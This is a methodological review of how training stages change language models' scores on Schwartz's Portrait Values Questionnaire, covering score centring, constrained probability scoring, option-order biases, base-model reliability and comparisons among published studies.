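# How Instruction Tuning, Preference Training and Reasoning Training Change Language Models' Schwartz Value Scores

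## Schwartz's values, the questionnaire and the stages of training

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, set out in 1992, is the model of human values that psychologists use most. It holds that people everywhere recognise the same ten broad goals in life but rank them differently. To measure the ranking, researchers often use the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which describes a series of people and asks respondents how much each one is like them.

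Since at least 2023, researchers have also given the PVQ to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chat models tend to rate care for others and fairness high and power low. Developers train these models in several stages before release, and the scores alone do not show which stage produced this pattern.

### The ten values

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. People differ mainly in how they rank these values. Nearly everyone approves of both kindness and success, but people differ in which they give up when the two conflict.

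The ten values fall into four groups. Self-transcendence includes benevolence (concern for the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (understanding and protection of all people and nature). Its opposite is self-enhancement, which includes power (status and control over people or resources) and achievement (success by social standards). Openness to change, which includes self-direction and stimulation, is the opposite of conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism (pleasure for oneself) belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

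Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others. Readers can use this structure to check a profile, since a respondent who scores high on benevolence and universalism should score low on power. One who scores high on all three either has an unusual character or tends to agree with everything. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, splitting universalism, for instance, into concern for justice, tolerance and care for nature. Studies of language models use both the 10-value and 19-value versions.

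### From ratings to a profile

One of the PVQ's portraits for the value of power describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents rate how much this person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Only the lowest two of the six steps deny a likeness, because people tend to think it socially desirable to find values important (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021). The questionnaire never mentions values. It has versions of 21, 40 and 57 items, but Schwartz and Cieciuch note that the shortest separates only seven of the ten values.

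Scoring starts with a plain average of the ratings on the portraits that belong to one value. Researchers then usually centre the result:

centred score = (mean rating on that value's items) − (mean rating on all items)

Suppose a respondent rates three benevolence portraits 5, 6 and 5, and averages 4.1 over the whole questionnaire. The benevolence score is 5.33, and subtracting the overall average gives a centred score of +1.23. A second respondent with the same priorities who marks everything half a point lower gets the same centred score. This subtraction matters a good deal for language models, which may favour one number whatever the portrait describes. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) applied it to six models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and call it the recommended practice in value research. According to *GYROval* (2026), the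 newer Value Portrait benchmark, which draws its items from real users' queries, also subtracts the overall mean.

Centring makes the scores depend on one another, so a drop in one value's raw score raises the centred scores of the others. If all ten values carry equal weight and a model's raw power score drops by two points, its overall mean drops by 0.2, and each of the other nine centred scores rises by 0.2 even though the model rated those portraits exactly as before. A study that uses centred scores can therefore find that benevolence rose after training, while one that uses raw ratings of the same model finds no change.

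### How people and chat models score

People in different countries rank values in a surprisingly similar order. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, using an older questionnaire that asks directly about the importance of abstract values. Benevolence came first, self-direction and universalism tied for second, and power came last. The order was almost the same among schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54.

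Schwartz and Cieciuch later collected answers to the 57-item PVQ from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The median centred scores were about +0.7 and +0.8 for the two kinds of benevolence, and about −1.3 and −1.4 for the two kinds of power. Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to call these figures norms because most of the samples were convenience samples and the questionnaire failed the strict statistical test needed to compare averages between groups.

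Ordinary people already have a broadly prosocial profile, with high benevolence, fairly high universalism and very low power. It is therefore unremarkable for a chat model to score higher on benevolence than on power. The results that need explaining are the size of the gap between the two scores and the places where the model's ranking of values differs from the human one.

In an early report, *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) compared four models' centred PVQ scores with the medians from the 49 groups. They gave the 57-item questionnaire to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times each in August 2023. All four models scored above the human median on universalism and below it on power and achievement. On benevolence, some scored above the median and others below. The researchers also gave the models a mental-health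 dilemma that set universalism against power, and every model chose the universalist option in all ten runs.

Two features of the design limit what these results mean. The prompt told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement matched the style they wanted. The answers therefore describe what a model takes its developers' intentions to be, which may differ from what it would answer about itself. The significance tests are based on the variation between ten runs of one model. They show that a model's scores consistently differ from the human median, but not how unusual its profile would be among individual people, who vary far more than ten runs of a chatbot.

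Later work has mostly found the same pattern. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes a "superficially coherent prosocial profile", with universalism and benevolence high and power and achievement low. It also lists security among the favoured values, whereas Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found security below the human median in most of the models they tested.

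Data from Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, suggest that prompt format is one reason for the disagreement. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model, the prompt of Hadar-Shoval and colleagues 300 times in each of several formats. The model's score for the security of society was half a point below its average when all 57 items were in one message, but 0.6 points above when the items were asked one after another in a conversation. Because the format can change security scores this much, they are poor evidence for the effects of training.

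The single-message results can also be roughly compared with people's scores. Hyland and colleagues' published means appear to run from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6, but centring removes this shift. Where the 57-item version splits a value, the table shows the average of its parts.

| Value | People (medians, 49 groups) | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.76 | +1.44 |
| Self-direction | +0.59 | +0.33 |
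| Security | +0.30 | +0.01 |
| Universalism | +0.26 | +1.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.23 | −0.43 |
| Achievement | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Stimulation | −0.11 | −0.52 |
| Conformity | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | −1.55 |
| Power | −1.37 | −2.32 |

The model and people rank the values similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but the model's scores span 3.8 points and the human medians span 2.1. The largest difference is on universalism, which scores 1.2 points higher in the model and ranks first there, compared with fourth among people. The comparison covers only one model under one prompt, and that prompt was about the wishes of the model's creators.

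Low power scores are also less consistent across models than high universalism scores. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item PVQ to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as great for self-transcendence items as for openness items. Only DeepSeek R1 rated power and achievement items clearly lower; the estimates for Gemini and ChatGPT were negative but uncertain. In the explanations for their ratings, DeepSeek R1 wrote that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions, while Gemini took success to mean doing its job well and chose "a little like me". A rating of 1 on a power portrait can thus express either modesty or a denial of having any wants, and PVQ scores don't distinguish the two.

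### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it in passages from books, articles and websites. The result is a base model, which continues documents. It may follow a questionnaire item with a rating or with another item, so even getting a score from it is difficult. Any tendency towards one rating over another comes from the pretraining text. What people write may not match how they rate themselves, so a base model won't necessarily reproduce the human column of the table.

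Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model further on example requests paired with good answers. The model learns to answer a request instead of extending it, and to write in the voice of an assistant. The examples can affect a PVQ score even if they never mention wealth or status, because the model now answers questions about what "you" are like as a helpful assistant would.

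Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) skip the reward model and raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Graders commonly favour helpful and harmless answers, so preference training is the obvious candidate to explain high scores on care and low scores on power.

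Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. One method is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests. Another is imitation, where a model trains on reasoning written by a different model. Neither method is designed to change values, so any change in PVQ scores is either a side effect of the training or a result of the extra text the model now writes before it gives a rating.

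The instruction-tuned checkpoint that developers release as an assistant has usually had preference training as well. Comparing a matched pair, meaning a base model and an instruction-tuned checkpoint with the same pretraining, therefore measures the combined effect of all training after pretraining. This comparison alone cannot show which later stage caused a difference in value scores.

The word "base" also varies in meaning between papers. Ye and colleagues use it for a model that has had only pretraining, as does the rest of this report. Hyland and colleagues write of "base-model profiles" when they describe the results of Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, but they mean profiles without a persona prompt, and all four of those models were finished chatbots. A reader who took the phrase literally would conclude that pretraining alone produces high universalism and low power, which is the point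 in dispute. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which tests ways of steering the values a model expresses, uses "base responses" for output without any intervention. In work on reasoning models, "base" may also mean a non-reasoning version or the same model answering directly.

### Creation, amplification or redirection

Post-training could have produced the prosocial profile in three ways, and each predicts something different about a matched pair.

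- **Creation:** the base model's profile is flat, or its ups and downs bear no relation to the later profile.
- **Amplification:** the base model already has the later ordering, and post-training widens the gaps.
- **Redirection:** the base model has a definite ordering of its own, and post-training replaces it with a new one.

These labels, and the test that goes with them, are a device made for the present question and not an established method.

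In a simple example with three values, a chat model has centred scores of +0.9 for benevolence, +0.6 for universalism and −1.5 for power. We can't tell how post-training changed these scores without knowing what they were before it.

| Base model (benevolence, universalism, power) | Chat model | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3, +0.2, −0.5 | +0.9, +0.6, −1.5 | Amplification by three |
| 0, 0, 0 | +0.9, +0.6, −1.5 | Creation |
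| −0.4, +0.1, +0.3 | +0.9, +0.6, −1.5 | Redirection |

Benevolence and universalism rise in every row. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that both rise after instruction tuning in most of its comparisons, so this finding alone is compatible with all three accounts. To choose between them, we need the base model's whole value profile, and we need to know that it is real.

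In real pairs, no single factor will convert all ten scores in one profile into those in the other. The scale also stops at 6, so a value that starts high has little room to rise. GPT-4o-mini's average on the universalism items about justice, for example, was already at the top of the scale. This limit can make amplification look weaker than it is. It can also make amplification look like a change in the order of values if one value reaches 6 while another is still rising.

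Noise is the more serious problem, and it is worst when the base profile is nearly flat, which is also where the question is most interesting. In the first row of the table, the gap between benevolence and power grows from 0.8 to 2.4, a factor of three. Suppose instead that the measured base gap is 0.1, give or take 0.2. The factor is then 24 if we use the measured gap, 8 if the true gap is 0.3, and meaningless if the true gap is −0.1, since power would have started above benevolence. The same answers could therefore reflect an enormous amplification, a small redirection, or creation.

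Comparing the order of the values avoids dividing by a tiny number, but noise can still mislead. If a base model's ten scores were pure noise, their rank correlation with the later profile would vary around zero with a standard deviation of one third, so a correlation of 0.3 from a single pair of profiles is not evidence of amplification. Noise can also hide a real resemblance. If it makes up half the variance in the base scores, a base profile with the same true shape as the later one will correlate with it at only about 0.7, even if the later profile has no error. Repeating the questionnaire with the items reordered or reworded helps with both problems, because only a real ordering should recur.

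Repeating the questionnaire does not help when a base model answers 4 to every item, because centring turns its ratings into the same ten zeros each time. Under the test above, this counts as creation. But the model would also produce these zeros if it had absorbed a strong preference for kindness over power and failed to connect the portraits with the numbers on the scale. A flat profile therefore supports creation only when another measure shows that the model can tell the portraits apart.

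## Getting a questionnaire score from a base model

A base profile can look flat because of how researchers ask the questions. A base model continues documents, so after a portrait and its rating scale it may write the instructions for the next page, or a paragraph from a psychology paper that reprints the item, rather than a number. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues judged that base models could not reliably write out ratings, so they used constrained scoring, which takes the answer from the model's probabilities rather than from its written text.

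### From probabilities to a rating

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In constrained scoring, researchers end the prompt where a rating belongs, for example after the word "Answer:", and look up the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "6". They then rescale these six probabilities to add up to 1.

There are two common ways to turn the six probabilities into a score. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, ranked the options and took the most likely one. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also reports an expected score, for the seven models that returned probabilities. On a six-point scale this is:

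expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 6 × p(6)

The choice between the most likely score and the expected score matters most for base models, whose probabilities are often nearly even. If a model gives "5" a probability of 0.18 and each of the other five options 0.164, its most likely score is 5 and its expected score is 3.52. The most likely score makes a slight preference look strong, while the expected score is almost the same as the 3.5 that even probabilities would give.

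Rescaling can also hide a failure to answer. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability on "5", 0.2% on each of the other five digits, and the remaining 98% on words that don't begin an answer. After rescaling, "5" has a probability of 0.5 and the expected score is 4.1, the same as for a model that originally put 50% on "5" and 10% on each of the other digits.

### The effect of option order

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to whichever option comes first and 0.1 to each of the other five, whatever the portrait describes. If the options are listed from 1 to 6, its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 2.5. If they are listed from 6 to 1, it is 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 4.5.

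| Order of options | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6 to 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The model scores 3.5 on every item and therefore on every value, but its answers contain no information about values. It looks moderate because of this score, and it looks varied because samples pooled from the two orders would contain 30% ones, 30% sixes and 10% of each rating in between. Any model that responds only to position also scores 3.5, because if it scores x in one order, it scores 7 − x in the other.

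Averaging over both orders therefore prevents a position habit from being mistaken for a high or low score, but it does not recover the preferences hidden by that habit. Suppose a base model and its instruction-tuned checkpoint would both rate benevolence 5 and power 2 if they ignored position, but the base model answers by position 80% of the time and the tuned model 20% of the time. After averaging, the base model scores 3.8 on benevolence and 3.2 on power, while the tuned model scores 4.7 and 2.3. The gap between the two values grows from 0.6 to 2.4. This would count as fourfold amplification under the test in the previous section, although training has changed only how often the model answers by position.

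A model can also favour a label instead of a position. If 1 always means "not like me at all", a model that favours the digit "1" will score low in both orders. To cancel this habit, researchers have to leave the digits in place and swap the descriptions, so that 1 means "very much like me". The research that *GYROval* reviews suggests that label habits are stronger than position habits, and that neither warning a model about shuffled options nor asking it to reason first removes the bias.

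### Evidence from survey questions

The main evidence that such habits govern base models' answers comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey. They rescaled the probabilities of the answer letters, as in constrained scoring of the PVQ.

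Every model favoured the letter A, and most models of a few billion parameters or fewer did so very strongly. The preference persisted even when A was not the first option in the list. With GPT-2, an early base model, reversing the order of the answers to the question about sex could change the apparent population from male to female.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then asked each question with the answer options in many different orders, or every possible order where practical, and averaged the results. The base models' averaged answers were almost evenly spread across the options, whatever the question or model size. Larger models had seemed to give more varied answers before this adjustment, but that trend disappeared. Instruction-tuned models preferred option A about as strongly as base models did. After averaging, though, their answers differed much more from question to question,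 so the content of the questions had at least some effect, but this does not show that their answers were closer to people's.

These questions ask for facts about a person, such as sex or health insurance, and a base model has no particular person to describe. An even split is a sensible prediction for sex but a poor one for whether someone has given birth in the past year, since most people answer no. Base models gave nearly even answers to both questions. The researchers also tested selected models on opinion and values surveys, and again found answers more evenly spread than those of any human group they compared. None of these surveys was the PVQ, but reading PVQ answers with the same method is open to the same biases.

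Later studies show that models are still more likely to choose some numbers than others after instruction tuning. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares which whole numbers from 1 to 30 models choose, using 15 matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Several base models chose almost uniformly. OLMo-2-7B, for instance, gave its most likely number a probability of 0.045, against 0.033 for an even split. Choices were less uniform after instruction tuning in all 15 pairs, and in some pairs the most likely numbers also changed. Qwen3-1.7B chose 17 at five times the even rate before tuning and almost never afterwards. Training can therefore change a model's ratings by changing which digits it tends to choose, without any change in values.

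Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a related pattern in 56 instruction-tuned models. The personality questionnaire they used includes pairs of opposites such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with the first tend to disagree with the second. Models that gave high ratings to one kind of statement tended to give high ratings to the other too, and five models gave all 300 items the same rating. A tendency to choose ratings towards one end of the scale explained 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people.

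The PVQ has no reversed items of this kind, since each portrait describes someone who holds the value. Reversing the order of the answer options does not help either, because a model that agrees with every description will agree in both orders. Centring removes a tendency to agree that is equal across items. The finding is therefore a strong objection to comparing models' raw PVQ scores, but a weaker one to comparing the order of values within each model.

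One way to avoid numbered options is to let the model answer in its own words. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) wrote survey questions as an interview, let the model continue as the participant, and had another model sort the replies into the survey's categories. The sorting agreed fairly well with an expert's (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). The base models' replies partly reproduced the differences between political, religious and income groups. Although these models were newer than most of those in the American Community Survey test, and the prompts described the participant, the result shows that a base model can hold information about opinions that would be missed if we only looked at its nearly equal probabilities for each option.

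### Do constrained scores match written answers?

Constrained scoring is useful only if the probabilities reflect what the model would write. For instruction-tuned models, the evidence is mixed. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the first token's probabilities often misrepresent the written answer, especially on sensitive topics where a model may refuse. A chat model that is about to write "As an AI, I have no personal values" still gives the six digits some probability, and rescaling turns those probabilities into a rating. *Look at the Text* (2024) adds that written answers change less when the prompt changes. But *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) finds close agreement between constrained scoring and written answers on fixed-option questions from the World Values Survey. The two methods probably agree best when the prompt makes the model unlikely to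 write anything except an option.

For the PVQ itself, Song and colleagues compared the constrained and free-form profiles of four instruction-tuned checkpoints. The rank correlations across the ten values were:

| Instruction-tuned checkpoint | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .74 |
| Gemma3-4B | .88 |
| Gemma3-27B | .98 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .54 |

The two methods are almost interchangeable for Gemma3-27B but not for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With only ten values, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as Qwen3-30B-A3B's about one time in ten. The free-form answers may be part of the problem, since this model's free-form ratings separated the values less clearly than its constrained ratings did. A finding about Qwen3-30B-A3B based on constrained scores may therefore not apply to the ratings it writes for users.

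No equivalent test exists for base models, because they don't produce usable free-form ratings to compare with. Researchers have to assume that a method that works fairly well on instruction-tuned models also works on their base models.

### Prompts without a chat template

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout called a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Song and colleagues left the template out and gave both checkpoints in each pair the same plain text, so any difference in scores must come from the models' weights. But this means the instruction-tuned checkpoint has to answer outside the format in which it learned to be an assistant, and it may partly go back to continuing documents.

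An experiment on a different task gives some idea of the size of this effect. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose answers at random in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B had an error of about 0.20. The instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54 in its chat format and 0.46 in the plain format used for the base model, so the difference between the two versions was nearly a quarter smaller when both used the plain format. For OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning, the format made almost no difference (0.321 and 0.317).

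If value scores behave the same way, plain prompts will tend to understate the effect of post-training, by an amount that depends on the model. Researchers can measure this amount by running the instruction-tuned checkpoint with and without its chat template. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned checkpoints on plain prompts shows the effect of the changed weights, and adding the template shows how much more the assistant format contributes.

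### Early evidence on reliability

Serapio-García and colleagues were among the first to test whether questionnaire scores from base models are meaningful. They gave personality questionnaires to 18 models using 1,250 prompts, made by combining 50 short self-descriptions with different wordings of the instructions and response options. They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when scores on items meant to measure the same trait rise and fall together across respondents.

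PaLM 62B, a Google base model, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67 across traits. The alphas of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM 62B, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Scores on two questionnaires that cover the same five traits had an average correlation of 0.05 in the base model and 0.87 in the tuned one. Base versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral also failed this test, and a larger Llama 2 model did no better.

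A base model could have a stable profile and still get a low alpha. Alpha depends on differences between respondents, and here these came mostly from the self-descriptions in the prompts. A base model that ignored the descriptions and gave the same sensible ranking of traits every time would therefore have a low alpha. The results show only that base models did not consistently answer as the person described. A high alpha can also mislead. On a questionnaire without reversed items, such as the PVQ, a tendency to choose high numbers that varied from prompt to prompt would make the items rise and fall together and raise alpha.

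### Checks for a comparison

Studies that compare a base model with its instruction-tuned checkpoint should report the scores from each option order as well as their average. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved a small chat model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. An equivalent shift on the PVQ would be a full point, or nearly half the gap between people's highest and lowest value scores. If the ten values rank similarly under both option orders, the ranking probably reflects the portraits. Both checkpoints also need the same correction for option order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows that two common corrections can improve accuracy equally even though one changes how often answers vary with the order and the other changes which letters those varying answers favour.

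A model that gives the same answers every time a questionnaire is repeated may still change them when the wording changes. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item PVQ to four small chat models ten times each. Mistral-7B never changed an answer across the ten runs, but it kept only about 21% of its answers after small changes to the prompts. Song and colleagues rewrote every portrait to make its value less obvious. For example, someone who wants to be rich became someone whose bank balance must keep growing. Across eight chat models, the original and rewritten profiles had an average correlation of .72. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) varies more of the prompt for personality tests, using five versions of each part, including the instructions.

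A comparison also needs a chance baseline. Song and colleagues measured profile differentiation with eta-squared, the share of variation in item scores explained by the value each item targets. Even random scores give an eta-squared above zero, because the averages for the ten values will always differ a little. With 40 items, the expected figure is (10 − 1)/(40 − 1), or 0.231. A somewhat higher figure can still be due to chance, so they shuffled the value labels 1,000 times to see how high eta-squared would go. Qwen3-30B-A3B's free-form figure of 0.339 did not clearly pass this test (p = .096). Eta-squared also ignores the size of the gaps between values. A base model whose scores all lie between 3.4 and 3.6 can have a high eta-squared, so the scores should be reported with it.

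Finally, researchers should count invalid answers. For written ratings, these are refusals and numbers off the scale. They are rare in chat models that answer on a rating scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only 30 in its opinion-survey test. Constrained scoring always returns a number, so the equivalent measure is the total probability the model gives the six digits before rescaling. If that total is 99% for the instruction-tuned checkpoint and 5% for its base model, the base model's score describes only a small fraction of what it would have written.

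## Comparisons across released models

The first attempts to trace language models' values to their training compared whichever models researchers could get, from different developers and in different sizes. The main examples are four studies from 2022 to 2024. The models they tested are now several generations old, but two claims from these studies about base models still need to be evaluated. One is that base models have no particular values, and the other is that they answer questions about values more consistently than tuned models do.

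### An early profile of GPT-3

Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the Human Values Scale, the European Social Survey's 21-item version of the PVQ. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to the probabilities it assigns them. They presented each item 100 times at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1, and once at 0.

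When the researchers sent each item on its own, GPT-3 rated nearly everything as important, including power. They then repeated the test with the earlier items and GPT-3's answers included in each prompt, and the profile changed completely. Scores run from 1 to 6, averaged over temperatures:

| Value | Each item alone | Earlier answers included |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.84 | 5.42 |
| Universalism | 5.92 | 5.39 |
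| Benevolence | 5.95 | 5.30 |
| Stimulation | 5.14 | 5.25 |
| Hedonism | 5.17 | 4.01 |
| Achievement | 5.62 | 3.85 |
| Power | 5.34 | 2.92 |
| Tradition | 5.12 | 2.74 |
| Security | 5.87 | 2.69 |
| Conformity | 4.51 | 2.17 |

The high scores in the first column may come from a preference for the first option or for the digit 1. On this scale 1 means "very much like me", and researchers invert the answers before scoring, so a "1" scores 6. At a temperature of 0.1, six of the ten values averaged 6.0, so GPT-3 must have answered "1" almost every time, for power as well as benevolence. At a temperature of 1, power fell to 4.57 and benevolence only to 5.82. GPT-3 therefore gave "1" a lower probability on the power portraits, a difference that doesn't show at 0.1 because the model nearly always gives its most likely answer there.

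Including the earlier answers let GPT-3 rate each new portrait relative to the previous ones, but it also let one answer influence the next. The correlation between achievement and power scores rose from 0.17 to 0.92, and the one between universalism and stimulation fell from about zero to −0.94. The 21 answers may therefore contain much less information than 21 independent answers would.

The paper also lists average scores from human samples, but the figures for five values seem to be in the wrong columns. As printed, they rank security last and power above hedonism. Moving the figure under stimulation to security, and each of the next four one column to the left, would put power last, as in Schwartz and Bardi's samples. Either way, GPT-3 with its earlier answers in context scored higher than people on benevolence, universalism, self-direction and stimulation, and lower on power, security,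 tradition and conformity.

The very early GPT-3 model that produced this seemingly prosocial profile was probably not a base model. The result would matter a great deal if it were. Miotto and colleagues call the model only "DaVinci", but they give its request limit as 4,000 tokens. Most OpenAI models of the time had a limit of about 2,000, according to *Does the text-davinci-003 model support 4000 or 4096 tokens?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Text-davinci-003 had the larger limit but came out in late November 2022, after the paper, so the model was probably text-davinci-002.

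The LessWrong post *update to mysteries of mode collapse* reports that OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written answers and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. This is a form of instruction tuning, but human preferences helped determine the examples. The model's value profile is therefore weak evidence of what pretraining alone produces.

### Neutral scores for pretrained models

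The claim that base models have no particular values comes from Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*. They doubted that value systems designed for people suit language models, so they built a new one from models' own words with a method called ValueLex. They prompted 32 models, under many sampling settings, to list words for their values, then grouped the resulting 43,884 words by factor analysis and clustering. This gave three main values: Competence (accuracy, helpfulness), Character (empathy, kindness) and Integrity (fairness, transparency).

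The researchers scored each model with a sentence-completion test adapted from a 1950 clinical test. Models completed 50 openings such as "My greatest worry is", and GPT-4 rated how far each completion agreed with each value on a scale from 0 (conflict) to 6 (agreement), with 3 as neutral. GPT-4's ratings agreed well with human ratings (weighted kappa of 0.8).

Pretrained models scored close to neutral on every value. Instruction-tuned models scored slightly higher on all of them, and models that the paper calls "aligned" scored higher still. The paper describes this as greater "conformity", meaning closer agreement with the values, not greater similarity between models.

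Clear values appear in the scores only after tuning, which could mean either that tuning creates them or that base models write more completions irrelevant to the subject. In one of the paper's examples, the base version of Llama 2 was given the opening "I…" and wrote a question about upgrading a computer's memory. A rater can only mark that as neutral, and enough completions like it will pull any average towards 3. Suppose a base model addresses the subject in one completion out of five and scores 6 each time, while its other completions are irrelevant and score 3. It averages 3.6. A tuned model with a weaker preference averages 5 if it always stays on the subject and scores 5 each time.

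Base models gave more informative answers when the task was to list values. A base Llama model named family, happiness, work, money, health, religion and friends, among others. Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned model, named confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. When Biedma and colleagues analysed the pretrained models' words separately, they found four groups resembling Schwartz's: change, conservation, transcendence and enhancement. The change from base to tuned answers looks more like redirection, with an assistant's professional vocabulary replacing a human one. The lists include no ratings, though, and a base model that continues "List your values" may be reproducing the sort of list people post online.

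The three values also put base models at a disadvantage, because 25 of the 32 models that supplied the words had already had some tuning. Competence and Integrity largely reflect how an assistant describes its job, so a model that associates values with family and faith is unlikely to score well on them.

Learning about preference training from these scores is even harder. The instruction-tuned group contains only the two sizes of Tulu 2. The "aligned" group has 23 models, including GPT-4 and Gemini but also Vicuna, whose developers used only supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained group includes OpenAI's text-babbage and text-curie, although OpenAI lists the 001 versions of both among its fine-tuned models. Even if the labels were right, the instruction-tuned and "aligned" models would differ in many ways besides preference training. GPT-4 also complicates any simple trend, since it scored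 relatively low on Character, the value closest to benevolence and universalism.

### Two kinds of consistency

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that base models' answers stay fairly consistent when questions are reworded, whereas one might expect them to shift at random if the models had no values. They had GPT-4 generate more than 8,000 questions on some 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, used constrained scoring to read models' answers, and measured how far the probabilities moved between related questions. A score of 0 means no movement, and a complete reversal between two options scores 0.46.

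Base models answered more consistently than their tuned versions. For Llama 3 70B, average inconsistency within a US topic was 0.12 for the base model and 0.19 after tuning, compared with 0.29 for people. Most of the difference came from particular topics. The tuned model's inconsistency was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, compared with about 0.2 and 0.1 for the base model. The base models were also generally more consistent across paraphrases, though the paper's text and figure caption give conflicting results for Llama 3. Each base model shares its pretraining with its tuned version, so this comparison isolates the effect of tuning better than ValueLex's does, but the questions are about public controversies, not Schwartz's values.

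Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, used the 40-item PVQ itself and reached what looks like the contrary result. They tested 21 models from six families. Each model first exchanged a few messages with a copy of itself about one of five topics, such as chess or grammar, and then rated the portraits. The researchers correlated the order of the ten values after one topic with the order after another. Every tuned model kept its order better than its base version did. Some of the average correlations were:

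| Model | Type | Correlation between topics |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Tuned | .84 |
| Qwen-72B | Base | .73 |
| Zephyr-7B | Tuned | .62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Tuned | .48 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Tuned | .47 |
| Phi-2 | Base | .30 |
| Qwen-7B | Base | .18 |
| Llama-2-70B | Base | .17 |

For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite correlations of .66 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and .59 for adults followed from 20 to 28. A change of conversation topic is a much easier test of stability than eight years of life, so a model that scores below these figures is unstable by human standards, but a higher score is not enough to show human-like stability.

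The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Moore and colleagues measured how far a model's answers move, and a model whose answers stay near an even split can't move far. If its support for a policy goes from 45% to 55%, its majority answer flips, but the change scores only about 0.04 on their scale. A tuned model that goes from 10% to 90% scores about 0.32. Kovač and colleagues measured the order of the values, which changes easily when the scores are close together. If a base model's ten scores all lie between 3.4 and 3.6, shifts of a tenth of a point can rearrange the whole order. A model with weak preferences will therefore look steady on Moore and colleagues' measure and erratic on Kovač and colleagues' measure. This fits the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that base models' answers are nearly even once averaged over option orders.

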